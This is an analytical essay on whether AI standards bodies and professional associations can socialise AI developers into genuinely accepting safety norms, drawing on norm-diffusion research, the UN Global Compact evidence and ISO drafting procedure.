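# Whether standards bodies can socialise AI developers into accepting safety norms

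## Standards bodies, professional bodies and what it means to socialise a developer

Standards bodies write technical specifications and working procedures through a fixed process of drafting, comment and voting, then publish them for others to adopt. Adoption is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Professional bodies are associations of individual practitioners, such as engineers or computer scientists, that set expectations for their members' behaviour. Both now write rules for artificial intelligence. Some scholars think that these rules coordinate behaviour and also change a company's view of what it ought to do, if the company follows them for long enough or sends staff to help write them.

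Peter Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, made that claim about AI companies. He recommended using standards "to spread a culture of safety and responsibility among AI developers", both inside individual organisations and across the research community. Most of his report is about other things, chiefly how international standards could build trust between rival laboratories and spread good practice between countries. The argument about culture fills roughly a page near the end and has four parts, for which he cites work in institutional sociology (the study of how organisations take on the rules and habits of their surroundings).

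The criteria in a standard set expectations, so a laboratory that adopts a transparency standard commits itself to the view that transparency matters. A laboratory that adopts an international standard also acknowledges that outsiders have a stake in what it does internally. Researchers who follow the standard then repeat the same safe practices until these become routine. Engineers can also build a standard into their tools. Cihon's most concrete example is a software package with a safety checklist that a researcher has to work through before she can train a model. He expects using the package to reinforce safety, whoever the user is.

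It may, but the checklist guarantees only that people fill it in, and only for as long as someone keeps it in the software. It doesn't guarantee that the same researcher would stop to think about risks when working with a different package, and Cihon offers no case of a laboratory whose staff changed their minds in this way. He writes of researchers "internalizing as routine" a culture of safety, but this conflates habit with conviction, and the two can look alike from outside for years.

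Cihon was cautious about how much standards could achieve. His main precedent is ISO 14001, a standard for how a firm manages its environmental impact. By 2017 it had over 360,000 certifications in 171 countries, even though certification could cost more than $100,000 per facility. Yet it had not solved the larger environmental problems, and Cihon concluded that standards for AI "will not be a complete solution" either. He also thought market forces were too weak to produce standards for fundamental research, because customers have less power to demand a practice the further it is from an ordinary sale. This matters a good deal for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, because they make many of their most important safety decisions during training and internal testing, before customers see anything.

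### Who writes the rules

The main international venue for AI standards is SC 42 (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42), a subcommittee run jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Companies have no vote in it. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) describes ISO and IEC as private institutions that bring together national delegations with equal votes. An engineer at an AI company can take part by joining the committee that mirrors SC 42 in her own country, and that country's standards body can then appoint her to a group that drafts the standards. SC 42's publications cover terminology, the robustness of neural networks, risk management and, in ISO/IEC 42001, how an organisation governs its own AI work.

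Fort also lists features that should lower expectations of SC 42's ability to socialise developers. ISO and IEC act on proposals from their members rather than setting their own agenda, and they typically revise a standard every five years. They also charge for most of their standards, since royalties help to fund the two organisations. A machine-learning researcher seems unlikely to take her sense of duty from a document that she has to buy and that may be several years older than the system she is building.

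Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, run Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which drafts standards to support the EU's AI Act. The standards are formally voluntary, but a developer that wants to sell in the EU has legal reasons to read them.

The IEEE Standards Association is part of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional organisation for engineers, and its AI working groups admit individuals. When Cihon wrote, anyone interested could join one by getting in touch. One project then under way, P7001, aimed to define measures of transparency for autonomous systems.

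The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a government agency but not a regulator. It publishes the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and handling the risks of AI systems. It also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is a professional body. Its Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct, which includes the principle "Avoid harm", applies to members as individuals, whoever employs them. The Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to work on safety practices for the most capable models.

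These bodies can socialise only the people they reach, and each reaches different people. SC 42 reaches the employees who attend its meetings, and perhaps the compliance staff who later implement its standards. The ACM can reach programmers who have never heard of SC 42. The Frontier Model Forum deals with the people its member companies send, who may or may not influence decisions to release models. A company could have a seat on every committee and still employ researchers who have read nothing the committees publish.

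### Rules that pay and rules that cost

A product standard specifies a product's dimensions, how well it must perform and how to test it. A process standard specifies how an organisation works, for instance how it manages quality or security. Cihon also classifies standards by whether a firm gains from following or ignoring them, and this second distinction matters more for socialisation.

With interoperability standards, firms gain by following. A phone that can call only phones of the same model is worth little, so once most manufacturers use a common protocol nobody profits from abandoning it, and nobody has to police it. This is a coordination game. Pollution works differently. A factory that ignores a pollution standard saves money while its neighbours bear the harm. Cihon treats this as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by defecting whatever the others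 do, although all of them would be better off if everyone complied. Standards against harms of this sort need some outside institution to make them stick, such as a regulator, an auditor or a demanding customer, and he calls them "enforced standards". His examples sort like this:

| | Firms gain by following | Firms may gain by evading |
|---|---|---|
| **Product** | Wi-Fi protocols; the dimensions of shipping containers | Forest Stewardship Council rules for paper; European CE marking for product safety |
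| **Process** | Quality management (ISO 9001); information security (ISO/IEC 27001) | Environmental management (ISO 14001); functional safety of road vehicles (ISO 26262) |

Many safety standards for frontier AI belong in the right-hand column. Suppose a safety measure costs the developer *c* and prevents harm *s* to the developer, as well as harm to other people. If *c* > *s*, the developer's own interests favour skipping the measure, however large the harm to others. Some safety measures do protect the developer enough to be in its own interests. For example, a company whose model leaks customers' data loses customers, so *s* is large and the company has its own reasons to prevent leaks.

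Cihon notes that most international standards from ISO, IEC and IEEE are product standards that serve interoperability. Firms have a long record of adopting international standards voluntarily, but largely in cases where adoption suited them anyway. That record is weak evidence about standards that a firm would rather not follow.

*Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) draws on an analysis of more than 500 AI standards and distinguishes process-based standards from outcome-based ones. An organisation meets a process-based standard by carrying out procedures, such as assessing impacts or recording where its data came from, whatever the result. An outcome-based standard sets a level of performance and leaves the method open. NIST's framework is process-based. ISO/IEC technical reports on robustness and bias are closer to outcome-based,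 but they often don't set exact numerical thresholds.

Schiff warns that badly designed process standards lead to "checkbox compliance", in which staff complete the forms and carry on much as before. The same worry applies to ISO/IEC 42001 because it is a management-system standard, which prescribes how a firm sets, checks and revises its own goals, not what results the firm must reach. This complicates Cihon's argument. He expects a culture to form in researchers' daily work, and process standards are the kind most likely to enter that work, but they are also the easiest for a firm to satisfy on paper.

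### Norms, socialisation and internalisation

A norm is a shared expectation about how actors of a certain kind ought to behave. A standard is a document that may record a norm everyone in the field already holds, or set out one that hardly anyone holds yet. Many norms in AI research, such as crediting earlier work, developed without a standards committee.

*Socialization and Organized Political Violence*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Checkel (2013), takes its definition of socialisation from a 1969 book by Richard Dawson and Kenneth Prewitt. On that definition, a community socialises people by drawing them into its norms and rules over time. The end point is internalisation, which changes the actor more deeply than a change in behaviour does. Norms can also spread without socialisation. If every developer publishes a safety policy because investors expect one, the norm has spread even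 if no developer's convictions have changed.

*International Institutions and Socialization in Europe* (Checkel, 2005) considers three ways an institution might change its members' conduct: strategic calculation, role playing and normative suasion (being persuaded that something is right). If the norm is that developers should let outside experts test a model before its release, a company that calculates will comply because customers or regulators reward it for doing so. With role playing, the head of safety arranges the tests because that is what a head of safety does, and may never have considered whether they justify the delay. Managers who have been persuaded find the argument for outside testing convincing and would defend it to a colleague who wanted to release the model sooner.

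Only some of this counts as socialisation. Checkel distinguishes two depths of it. In Type I, a person has learned a role and acts as the group expects, whether or not she likes the role or agrees with it. In Type II, she accepts the group's norms as right, and may even adopt its interests or identity. Acting on calculation alone is neither type, since even in Type I conscious role playing has replaced conscious calculation. "Internalisation", in the strong sense of following a norm because one thinks it right, fits Type II.

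The routes can also follow one another. A company might set up a safety team because a large customer insisted, staff it with people who simply follow their job descriptions, and find five years later that some of them believe in the work and have persuaded a few executives. So a company that adopts safety norms for commercial reasons may still come to accept them later.

A developer is a company, and a company cannot be convinced of something in the way an engineer can. To say that a developer has accepted a norm must therefore mean that the people with authority over training and release think the norm is right, and that budgets, promotions and deadlines are consistent with that belief. Acceptance by more junior staff counts for less, because managers may still overrule conscientious researchers whenever a rival launches a product.

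### Telling acceptance from compliance that pays

Adoption is the easiest thing to observe, and it is compatible with all three routes. The earlier arithmetic shows the difficulty. Let *r* stand for everything that outsiders contribute, meaning rewards for complying and penalties for failing to, and let *v* stand for the weight that the developer itself gives to doing what the norm requires. Roughly, the developer complies when *v* + *r* + *s* > *c*. If *r* alone is larger than *c*, it complies even when *v* is zero, and an observer who sees the certificate on the wall has learned nothing about *v*. (Role playing fits the formula badly, since someone playing a role is not weighing anything up. But a role, too, depends on other people's expectations.)

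To learn about *v*, we can check whether the conduct persists when *r* has fallen to almost nothing and *c* is still high, so that the conduct is costly, unobserved and no longer rewarded. A developer might face these conditions after a government repeals a disclosure law, or when the developer uses a model only internally and no customer or auditor will check how carefully it ran the tests. If it keeps testing even though this delays a release, calculation is a poor explanation. Checkel expects that compliance based on coercion will probably be less durable than compliance that comes from learning new values.

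Persistence would show that a developer accepts a norm, but not that a standards body caused the acceptance. Checkel recounts that early studies of military socialisation mostly failed to allow for self-selection. The recruits who had supposedly learned their values from the army already held them when they enlisted. AI laboratories that volunteer for a safety standard may likewise have already cared about safety. Scholars of international relations, who took up socialisation decades after sociologists did, made a related mistake in their early studies. They recorded that a state had taken part in an institution and later adopted its norms, as when governments set up science bureaucracies that UNESCO had promoted, but paid little attention to what happened in between. One also cannot assume that people who spend enough time in a group come to identify with it, because that idea has support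 from laboratory experiments but, according to Checkel, little from outside the laboratory.

Developers can also influence standards bodies. Fort cites a description of these bodies' decisions as "industry-led and consensus-driven", and a committee that includes developers may write down what they already do. They will then adopt the standard promptly and with almost no effort. Useful evidence therefore includes what a developer did and argued for before it joined, and whether it had to change anything to meet the standard.

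The test can mislead in both directions. People break norms they sincerely hold, so a developer that drops a safety practice when a competitor is about to overtake it may have believed in the practice but cared more about surviving. A practice can also outlast its rewards because nobody has got round to cancelling it, or because the company's lawyers fear a lawsuit in ten years' time. A single case is weak evidence, and a practice deserves more weight if it has survived several occasions when keeping it put the developer at a disadvantage than if it has survived a year with no such occasion.

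Evidence of how developers behave when unobserved tends to arrive late, through incident investigations, court documents, leaks and former employees. Public statements of principle are of limited help, because a polished justification could as easily come from the communications department as from conviction. Checkel suggests that if people have internalised a norm, an interviewer might expect more unreflective answers, such as "this is simply how things are done here".

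People who change jobs may be more informative. In *Socialization and violence*, Checkel (2017) treats whether norms persist after someone leaves a group as something that varies and needs explaining. His cases are armed groups, gangs and soldiers, which are very different from software companies, but AI engineers also leave groups when they change employers. An engineer who moves from a laboratory with strict testing rules to one without them loses both the rewards for following the rules and the colleagues who saw her follow them. Her new colleagues can see whether she still asks for the tests.

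## How international bodies teach norms to states, and why firms respond differently

Much of the evidence that an outside organisation can change what its members want comes from research on governments. About fifteen countries had a national body to coordinate scientific research in the mid-1950s, and close to ninety did twenty years later. Finnemore (1993), in *International Organizations as Teachers of Norms*, concluded that UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, had taught these governments to want such a body.

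### UNESCO and the science councils

Finnemore found no correlation between the pattern in which states adopted science councils and several measures of their need for one. A country with many scientists might need to coordinate them, a developing economy might want research that helps its industry, and a country with dangerous neighbours might want weapons. She compared states by their scientific workforce, research spending, income per head and military spending to see whether they tended to reach a certain level before setting up a council.

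The Congo created its council in 1963, when it reported having nine scientists working in research and development. Cameroon created one in 1965, when it had eighty. Both countries spent less than 0.2 per cent of GDP on research and under 2.5 per cent of GNP on defence. Nine scientists could coordinate informally, so it is hard to see what problem a national council solved.

UNESCO's campaign began with a survey of its members' existing research councils. In 1961 Pierre Auger, a former head of its natural sciences department, published a report proposing an international service to advise governments on science policy. UNESCO then created a unit for this purpose, held regional conferences and published a long series of studies. It also sent missions to fifteen countries, including Algeria and Zambia, to help set up new science policy bodies.

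In Lebanon, UNESCO's teaching extended to drafting the law. Yvan de Hemptinne, a UNESCO official, reported on Lebanese science in 1961 and proposed an elaborate three-tier bureaucracy, which colleagues and the director-general made him simplify. His draft law guaranteed the new council at least 1 per cent of the state's budget. Lebanon's own scientific commission had written a different bill, so UNESCO sent back comments and a text combining the two, and foreign consultants kept arriving for years afterwards. The director-general told a colleague that he cared about the project for its value as an example.

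Some governments wrote their own laws, but nearly all of those laws cited a UNESCO conference as the prompt, and most largely followed its recommendations. Governments varied in their enthusiasm. In Tanzania, the draft constitution of a research council sat in the Ministry of Agriculture for about 14 months, and UNESCO's consultant took this as a sign that few people there really wanted a council, or that those who did had too little influence.

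All this is good evidence that the idea came from outside, but much weaker evidence that governments came to believe in it. Finnemore worked in UNESCO's archives in Paris and acknowledged that this risked exaggerating UNESCO's role. She would have preferred to consult archives in a range of national capitals.

Ten years earlier, Davis (1983), in *L'UNESCO et la promotion des politiques scientifiques nationales en Afrique sub-saharienne, 1960-1979*, reviewed about 45 reports from UNESCO's missions to tropical Africa and was less impressed. He wrote that the new science-policy institutions of the 1960s often existed in name only. He also found reasons for taking part that had little to do with conviction. Seventeen African states joined UNESCO in 1960, and its officials saw a chance to expand. When a movement began for a separate UN agency for science and technology, UNESCO's director-general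 called this unnecessary and argued that UNESCO should do more itself. Its science budget then rose by half. African governments were clients of foreign donors, which Davis counts among the reasons the new bodies spread. He also mentions that African research institutions were growing fast at the time, which gave some governments a practical use for planning.

We can't tell from the date of a founding law whether a government was playing a role, in Checkel's terms, or calculating that a council would please a donor. It would help to know which councils kept their budgets after the missions stopped.

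### From a few campaigners to most states

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, fitted many such cases into a life cycle with three stages. A few campaigners promote a new norm, and this is its emergence. If enough states adopt it, others follow quickly in what the two scholars call a norm cascade. Finally, people stop arguing about the norm because they have internalised it. Different people drive each stage, and for different reasons:

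| Stage | Who drives it | Main motives | How the norm spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Norm entrepreneurs, meaning people who campaign for a new norm | Empathy, altruism, belief in the idea | Persuasion |
| Cascade | States that have already adopted the norm, international organisations, campaign networks | Legitimacy, conformity, esteem | Praise and criticism, backed by sanctions and incentives |
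| Internalisation | Professions and bureaucracies | Hardly anyone thinks of doing otherwise | Training and habit |

Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, is their model of a norm entrepreneur. After witnessing the battle of Solferino in 1859, he helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. He and his colleagues had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured medical staff as spoils of war, and argued that protecting the wounded was compatible with winning. Campaigners need an organisation to work through, and its make-up affects which norms it promotes. At the World Bank, economists resisted norms about fighting poverty because they couldn't quantify many of the costs and benefits. A standards committee full of security engineers may similarly find it easier to write about access controls than about whether a developer should train a model at all.

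In a cascade, governments adopt the norm even without pressure at home. Finnemore and Sikkink attribute this to three motives. Governments want legitimacy abroad, partly because their own citizens judge them by what other countries think of them. They also conform to show that they belong. And leaders want others to think well of them and to think well of themselves. Finnemore and Sikkink call the whole process socialisation, although material rewards and punishments reinforce it. They use the term more loosely than Checkel does, so a cascade can include a great deal of compliance driven only by those material incentives.

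Internalised norms are hard to detect because people rarely discuss them. Few people today, for example, debate whether women should vote. If testing models for dangerous capabilities ever became a norm of this kind, developers would stop publishing explanations of why they do it.

Finnemore and Sikkink report that a norm rarely starts to cascade before about a third of states have adopted it. After the Seneca Falls convention of 1848, women's suffrage took until 1930 to reach twenty states, roughly a third of those then existing. Some 48 more countries followed in the next two decades. The ban on anti-personnel land mines spread much faster. About sixty states, roughly a third, supported it in May 1997, and 124 had signed the treaty by that December.

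It also matters which states adopt a norm. Some are critical, meaning the norm can't achieve its purpose without them. A state that neither made nor used land mines was not critical to the ban, whereas Britain and France, which both produced them, may have helped bring the ban to a tipping point when they signed up in mid-1997. The norm spread even though the United States refused to join, so not every critical state had to adopt it.

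The threshold is little help in predicting whether a norm held by a quarter of states will spread. Finnemore and Sikkink concede that scholars have no theory of why tipping occurs and cannot predict where or when it will. Successful norms passed through a third of states, but many others never reach that point. The temperance campaign, for example, failed even though it shared many of its organisers with the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage.

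Tallberg, Lundgren and colleagues (2018), in *Norm Adoption by International Organizations, 1980-2015*, object that research on norm entrepreneurs has concentrated on norms that succeeded, which may exaggerate how effective entrepreneurs are. They followed eight norms, including gender equality and sustainable development, through the decisions of 18 international organisations, recording when each organisation first referred to a norm and when it first devoted a full policy to it. Passing references were more common than full policies, and some organisations made only references. References depended partly on how prominent the norm was in society at large. Full policies were more likely where member states were already committed to liberal norms at home, though adopting a policy does not guarantee that it is carried out.

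The one-third figure also applies poorly to frontier AI. There are so few frontier developers that a third of them might be two companies. Nearly every developer is critical too, because a single one that ignores a norm against a dangerous practice could cause the harm the norm exists to prevent.

### Why a firm is a harder pupil

A newly independent state in 1960 wanted other states to treat it as one of their own, and only they could do so, so it was strongly drawn to copy what established states did. Finnemore and Sikkink therefore expect governments that feel insecure about their international standing to embrace new norms most eagerly. A firm gains much less from the recognition of its peers, which are mostly its competitors. It depends on customers, investors and recruits, who want different things from one another.

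Customers want a product that works and doesn't leak their data. Investors want growth, though they may worry about lawsuits. Recruits are probably the nearest thing a developer has to a community whose respect it needs, because experienced AI researchers are scarce and can choose among employers. A developer therefore has some reason to follow a safety norm that researchers care about. But it can satisfy recruits for purely commercial reasons, and it only has to satisfy them on matters they can find out about.

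Firms also face harsher competition than states, which rarely disappear because they adopted an unhelpful policy. Lebanon, for example, could survive whether it ran its research council well or badly. A developer that delays a model for six months of extra testing may lose customers to a rival that didn't, then investors, then the staff it needs for testing. But a company with a long lead or a very profitable side business can follow principles that would ruin a start-up, and a state at war may face more pressure than either.

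A state also can't relocate, so UNESCO's advisers could return to the same Lebanese council for years. A firm can move its headquarters, shift a project to a subsidiary in another country, sell itself or dissolve, and its people can start again under another name. After OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft. He returned within days, with a new board, and anyone who had spent years persuading the old board would have had to start again.

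Secrecy makes it harder for others to notice a violation. Laws that give women the vote or create a research council are public, and land mines leave victims. A developer's training runs and internal tests are trade secrets, and a standards body ordinarily knows only what the developer chooses to disclose about them. Disapproval is supposed to sustain a norm during the cascade, but people can't disapprove of something they never hear about. States also have secrets, especially about weapons programmes, so this is a difference of degree.

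Finally, authority in a firm is divided, so it matters a great deal whom a standards body persuades. Owners can replace managers, and managers can overrule the engineers, who may bring norms of their own from their training. UNESCO convinced the people around Lebanon's president, who could get a law passed. But the engineer an expert convinces on a standards committee may not be the person who sets the release date. Governments are divided too, as the 14 months in the Tanzanian ministry show, though they don't have shareholders who can sell their shares.

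However, a few founders with strong convictions can shape a company of a hundred people more thoroughly than any adviser can shape a state of millions. They can write their beliefs into its constitution, hire people who share them and turn down investors who don't. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, and in its 2018 charter it promised to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. A purely commercial company would be unlikely to promise that. But it is only a promise about a situation that may never arise, and the founders did not need a standards body to teach it to them. If such a company later joined a safety standard, self-selection would be a likelier explanation than socialisation.

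Better evidence would come from firms that started out hostile. Nicole Deitelhoff and Klaus Dieter Wolf (2013), in *Business and Human Rights*, argue that firms which have violated human-rights norms can become norm entrepreneurs, pressing those norms on others. They adapt a model first developed for repressive governments, in which outside criticism leads to denial, then to tactical concessions and sometimes to real compliance. If that's right, a developer that resisted safety testing in one year might be drafting the standard for it a few years later.

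But firms also have a commercial reason to spread norms. Cihon gives the example of the chemical company DuPont, which faced domestic regulation of chemicals that damage the ozone layer and then lobbied for international rules that would bind its competitors as well. DuPont may have cared about the ozone layer, but it had a commercial reason to lobby either way. A developer that campaigns for a safety standard after paying to meet it is in a similar position, so its campaign alone is weak evidence of its convictions.

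### An illustrative calculation

A small model makes it easier to see how conviction, reputation and competition combine. The numbers are invented and serve only as illustration. Suppose that a firm adopts a safety norm if

*m* + *r* ≥ *c* + *L*(1 − *n*)

Here *m* is the firm's inner commitment to the norm (the *v* of the earlier formula) and *r* is what it gains in reputation by adopting. On the other side, *c* is the direct cost, minus any harm that the measure spares the firm itself. *L* is the business it would lose if it adopted the norm and no rival did, and *n* is the share of rivals that have adopted. As more rivals adopt, the competitive loss shrinks, and it disappears when all of them have. Rearranging gives the share of rivals that the firm needs before it will join them:

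*n* ≥ 1 − (*m* + *r* − *c*)/*L*

Let *r* = 4, *c* = 3 and *L* = 10. A firm with commitment *m* = 2 moves only if *n*, the share of its rivals that have already moved, is at least 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. If its commitment rises to 5, the threshold falls to 1 − 6/10 = 0.4. With three rivals, the firm would wait for all of them at the lower commitment but only two at the higher one.

Now suppose that nobody is watching, so *r* = 0. The required shares become:

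| Inner commitment | Watched (*r* = 4) | Unwatched (*r* = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| *m* = 2 | 0.7 | 1.1, so it never adopts |
| *m* = 5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Once all three rivals have adopted the practice and outsiders are paying attention, the two firms look the same. Both adopt it, and both can say that safety is one of their values. A firm with no commitment would do the same, because its threshold is 0.9. The firm with *m* = 2 drops the practice only when outsiders stop paying attention, so by assumption nobody sees the change.

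Early adoption isn't proof of conviction either. Raising *r* from 4 to 7 lowers the less committed firm's threshold to 0.4, and so does raising *m* from 2 to 5. When a developer adopts a norm ahead of most of its rivals, an observer would have to know how much it stood to gain in reputation before attributing the decision to its principles.

The model also suggests why persuasion may have trouble getting started among firms. The first adopter faces *n* = 0, and with these numbers it needs *m* of at least 9, far more than either firm has. Only an extraordinarily committed founder, or a company with so little to fear from rivals that *L* is small, would go first. DuPont's strategy is the other solution, because rules that bind every competitor push *n* to 1. The firm with *m* = 2 then follows the norm while outsiders are watching, because 6 exceeds 3, but not once they stop, because 2 is less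 than 3.

The formula treats the firm as a single decision-maker and assumes that it knows what its rivals are doing, although secrecy often leaves it with only their word. It also holds *m* fixed at the moment of decision, whereas the case for socialisation is that *m* can grow while reputation keeps firms following the practice. Only studying firms can show whether *m* does grow among them.

### The UN Global Compact as a test on firms

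The United Nations tried to teach norms to companies much as UNESCO had taught them to states. Kofi Annan, then secretary-general, announced the Global Compact in 1999 and launched it in July 2000. Firms that joined promised to respect nine principles on human rights, labour and the environment, drawn from international agreements. The UN added a tenth, on corruption, in 2004. The Compact's main designer, John Ruggie, unusually had a worked-out theory of how norms spread. Finnemore and Sikkink name him among the leaders of constructivism, the school of international relations that studies how shared ideas shape what states want.

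Ruggie called the Compact's core a learning forum. Companies would submit case studies of how they had put the principles into practice and discuss them with UN officials, unions and campaigners. The participants would agree on what good practice was and publish the results. Ruggie hoped that good practices would drive out bad ones through dialogue, openness, advocacy and competition. He did not design the Compact as a regulator. A firm needed a letter from its chief executive to join and then had to report its progress each year, but nobody at the Compact checked whether the reports were true. At first, a firm could go four years without filing a report before the Compact removed it. A rule change in 2009 cut this to two years.

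Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, tested whether this worked. (Bluewashing means using the UN's blue flag to distract from a poor record.) They followed 2,950 listed American companies from 2000 to 2010, only 42 of which were members. They measured conduct using ratings by outside analysts, who gave each firm points for "strengths" and for "concerns". The strengths were mostly programmes and policies, such as a recycling scheme or a written commitment on human rights, and a firm could earn them even if the programme did little. The concerns included hazardous waste, substantial emissions and labour controversies in the supply chain, all of which cost more to put right. Earlier research on the same ratings had found that environmental concerns tracked actual pollution but environmental strengths didn't.

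Comparing members with non-members would have been misleading, because firms choose whether to join. Firms that later joined already had more strengths and more concerns than the rest, which suggests that some wanted to repair a damaged reputation. Berliner and Prakash therefore compared how each member's ratings changed after it joined with how non-members' ratings changed over the same years. Relative to non-members, firms that joined gained about one strength (1.13), reflecting more inexpensive practices, and about half a concern (0.53), reflecting a worse record on expensive ones.

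The estimated rise in concerns shrank by roughly a third or a half when each member was matched with five non-members of similar size and profits, or with five from the same sector. In another version, which counted ratings points and excluded firms that had scored zero throughout, the rise in strengths was no longer statistically significant, and the rise in concerns was significant only at the 10 per cent level. An attempt to isolate the effect of membership used the number of other firms in the same sector that had joined, on the theory that firms copy their peers. It produced estimates several times larger than the rest.

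Their size is more a reason to doubt the method than to believe the effect, because when many firms in a sector join, critics may well be attacking that sector more anyway.

Forty-two firms are not many, and the ratings may partly reflect how closely each firm is watched. A labour concern records a major recent controversy, and a company that has just put the UN's name on its website may attract journalists and campaigners who would otherwise have ignored it. Berliner and Prakash checked for this with a model that allows for differences in scrutiny. In that model, members received more attention for their strengths but not for their concerns, and the main result held. However, the model couldn't control for fixed differences between individual firms, so it doesn't fully remove the worry. The study gives fairly good grounds for thinking that membership didn't improve costly conduct in these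 firms, but weaker grounds for thinking that membership made it worse.

The Compact's defenders had made their case before this comparison appeared. Georg Kell, the Compact's executive director, said in 2010 that the entry barrier was deliberately low so that companies with serious problems could join the conversation, learn from others and improve. That would explain why members started with more concerns, but not why the concerns grew after they joined. Andreas Rasche, Sandra Waddock and Malcolm McIntosh wrote in 2013 that learning and arguing gradually socialise companies into new rules. Wagaki Mwangi, Lothar Rieth and Hans Peter Schmitz emphasised active local networks that same year, in which firms learn from one another.

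The defenders could also cite two favourable studies. A 2010 study by Patrick Bernhagen and Neil Mitchell of the world's two thousand largest companies found that members were more likely to have human-rights policies. Mwangi and her colleagues found that members among the largest car makers and utilities were more likely to report under a recognised sustainability standard. But neither study accounted for firms having chosen to join, and policies and reports are easy changes to make. Berliner and Prakash also found changes of this easy kind. A third study, of the hundred largest companies on the Johannesburg stock exchange, found that membership made no difference to how they checked for human-rights risks.

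The defenders' strongest argument is that the teaching works gradually. Some of the 42 firms joined as late as 2009 and the data stop in 2010, so there was little time for their convictions to change. The comparison also treats all members alike, whether they sent senior managers to every meeting or did nothing after signing the letter. The United States had an active local network, so the defenders' theory implies that American members should have benefited somewhat, but nobody measured which of them took part. A fairer test would compare members that attended regularly with members that stayed away, and follow both for longer.

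Even so, the pattern fits the illustrative model. A firm improved its reputation by signing, whatever it did afterwards, but cleaning up its supply chain cost as much as before. Members also couldn't tell whether their rivals had changed, because nobody verified the reports. Some of the people who attended the meetings may have been convinced. If so, they either lacked the authority to spend the company's money or hadn't yet persuaded those who had it.

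Berliner and Prakash thought the Compact might become the foundation of something stronger, and didn't recommend scrapping it. They noted that it had shortened its reporting deadlines and begun to expel more of the firms that never reported. But a company could meet the new deadlines just by filing a report, without changing anything in its factories.

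## Learning and persuasion inside standards committees

People on a standards committee have to produce a text together. They argue over single sentences with the same colleagues for two or three years, and they have to give reasons when they object. Members of the Global Compact, by contrast, could attend its meetings, describe what their companies were doing and leave without agreeing on anything. If taking part in an outside body can change what a developer's staff think is right, a drafting committee is more likely to do so than a learning forum like the Compact.

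ISO/IEC 42119-8 is an example of how such a group works. It is a planned document on testing generative AI systems that take text prompts and return text, such as chatbots. Singapore proposed it, and it was on the agenda when SC 42, the ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, held its plenary there in April 2026.

### From proposal to publication

ISO/IEC (2026) set out the procedure in their joint directives. Most of the votes belong to participating members, which are national standards bodies that have undertaken to play an active part in a committee. A full International Standard normally goes through these stages:

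| Stage | What happens | Time allowed | What the project needs to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | National bodies vote by correspondence on whether to start | 8 to 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members voting; in a committee as large as SC 42, at least five must also offer experts |
| Preparatory | A working group writes a draft | Set for each project | Consensus in the group |
| Committee | National bodies comment on the draft | 8 to 16 weeks per draft | Consensus, as judged by the chair |
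| Enquiry | All national bodies vote | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | All national bodies vote on the final text | 6 weeks | The same majorities |
| Publication | Staff correct errors and publish | 6 weeks | Nothing further |

42119-8 is taking a shorter route because it will be a Technical Specification, a type of document for subjects that are still developing. After the working group finishes, a Technical Specification needs only an eight-week ballot and approval from two-thirds of the participating members who vote. The committee stage is optional.

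The project was also further along in April 2026 than the word "proposal" suggests. *Artificial intelligence*, an entry in the project list of the German standards body DIN, gives the starting date as 12 September 2025, and by mid-2026 ISO listed the project as an approved work item for which a working group had prepared a draft. ISO and IEC cancel projects that fail to reach the approval stage within 36 months, so this one has until about September 2028 if they count from the German date. *Singapore pushes faster global AI-standards framework* (Galvez, 2026) reported that officials at the plenary were worried about speed.

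National bodies and some non-profit organisations that have liaison status with the committee can propose a project, but companies can't. An engineer who wants SC 42 to start one therefore usually begins by winning over her country's mirror committee, where she may have to convince her employer's domestic competitors as well as academics and civil servants. A national body that votes against a proposal must give a reason or its vote doesn't count, but the committee's secretariat isn't allowed to judge whether the reason is good.

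*ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, which Britain's national standards body, BSI, posted for comment, gives Singapore's reasons. Organisations assess these systems inconsistently, which makes their results hard to compare. The new document would cover red teaming, in which people or other models try to provoke a system into misbehaving, and benchmarking, in which testers score it against criteria set in advance. It would leave out attacks such as data poisoning (tampering with a model's training data) and wouldn't specify quantities such as the minimum number of prompts a tester must try.

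According to the proposal, industry, "including model developers", was increasingly asking for such a standard, and developers already cited red teaming in the documents they release with their models. If so, they didn't need SC 42 to teach them that they should do it, but they might still learn what counts as doing it properly. If a developer tries three hundred prompts and reports no serious failures, other testers could explain why they wouldn't trust that result, but the finished document will not require the developer to try more.

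Participants meet in the working group. 42119-8 belongs to Joint Working Group 2, which SC 42 shares with the subcommittee on software engineering. Countries and certain liaison organisations appoint its experts, who act in a personal capacity and not as official representatives. The rules keep the same people attending. Only registered experts may take part, apart from guests, who can come to two meetings at most, and ISO and IEC can remove a country's experts if they stop contributing.

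Suppose an engineer from an AI developer comes to a committee meeting believing that a company's own staff can test its models well enough. A tester from a government institute shows the group several failures that a company's internal team had missed. The engineer can concede the point without asking her national body, because she doesn't speak for it. She may still hesitate, because her employer pays her salary and air fare whatever capacity she acts in.

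At the committee stage, most of the argument moves into writing. National bodies submit comments, and the committee must respond to each one. While a draft is out for comment or ballot, delegates may not formally discuss it in official meetings or use the official IT systems to circulate their positions. They can still discuss it informally, and their national mirror committees have to decide what to submit. By the approval ballot, delegates have little left to persuade each other about because nobody can make further technical changes to the text.

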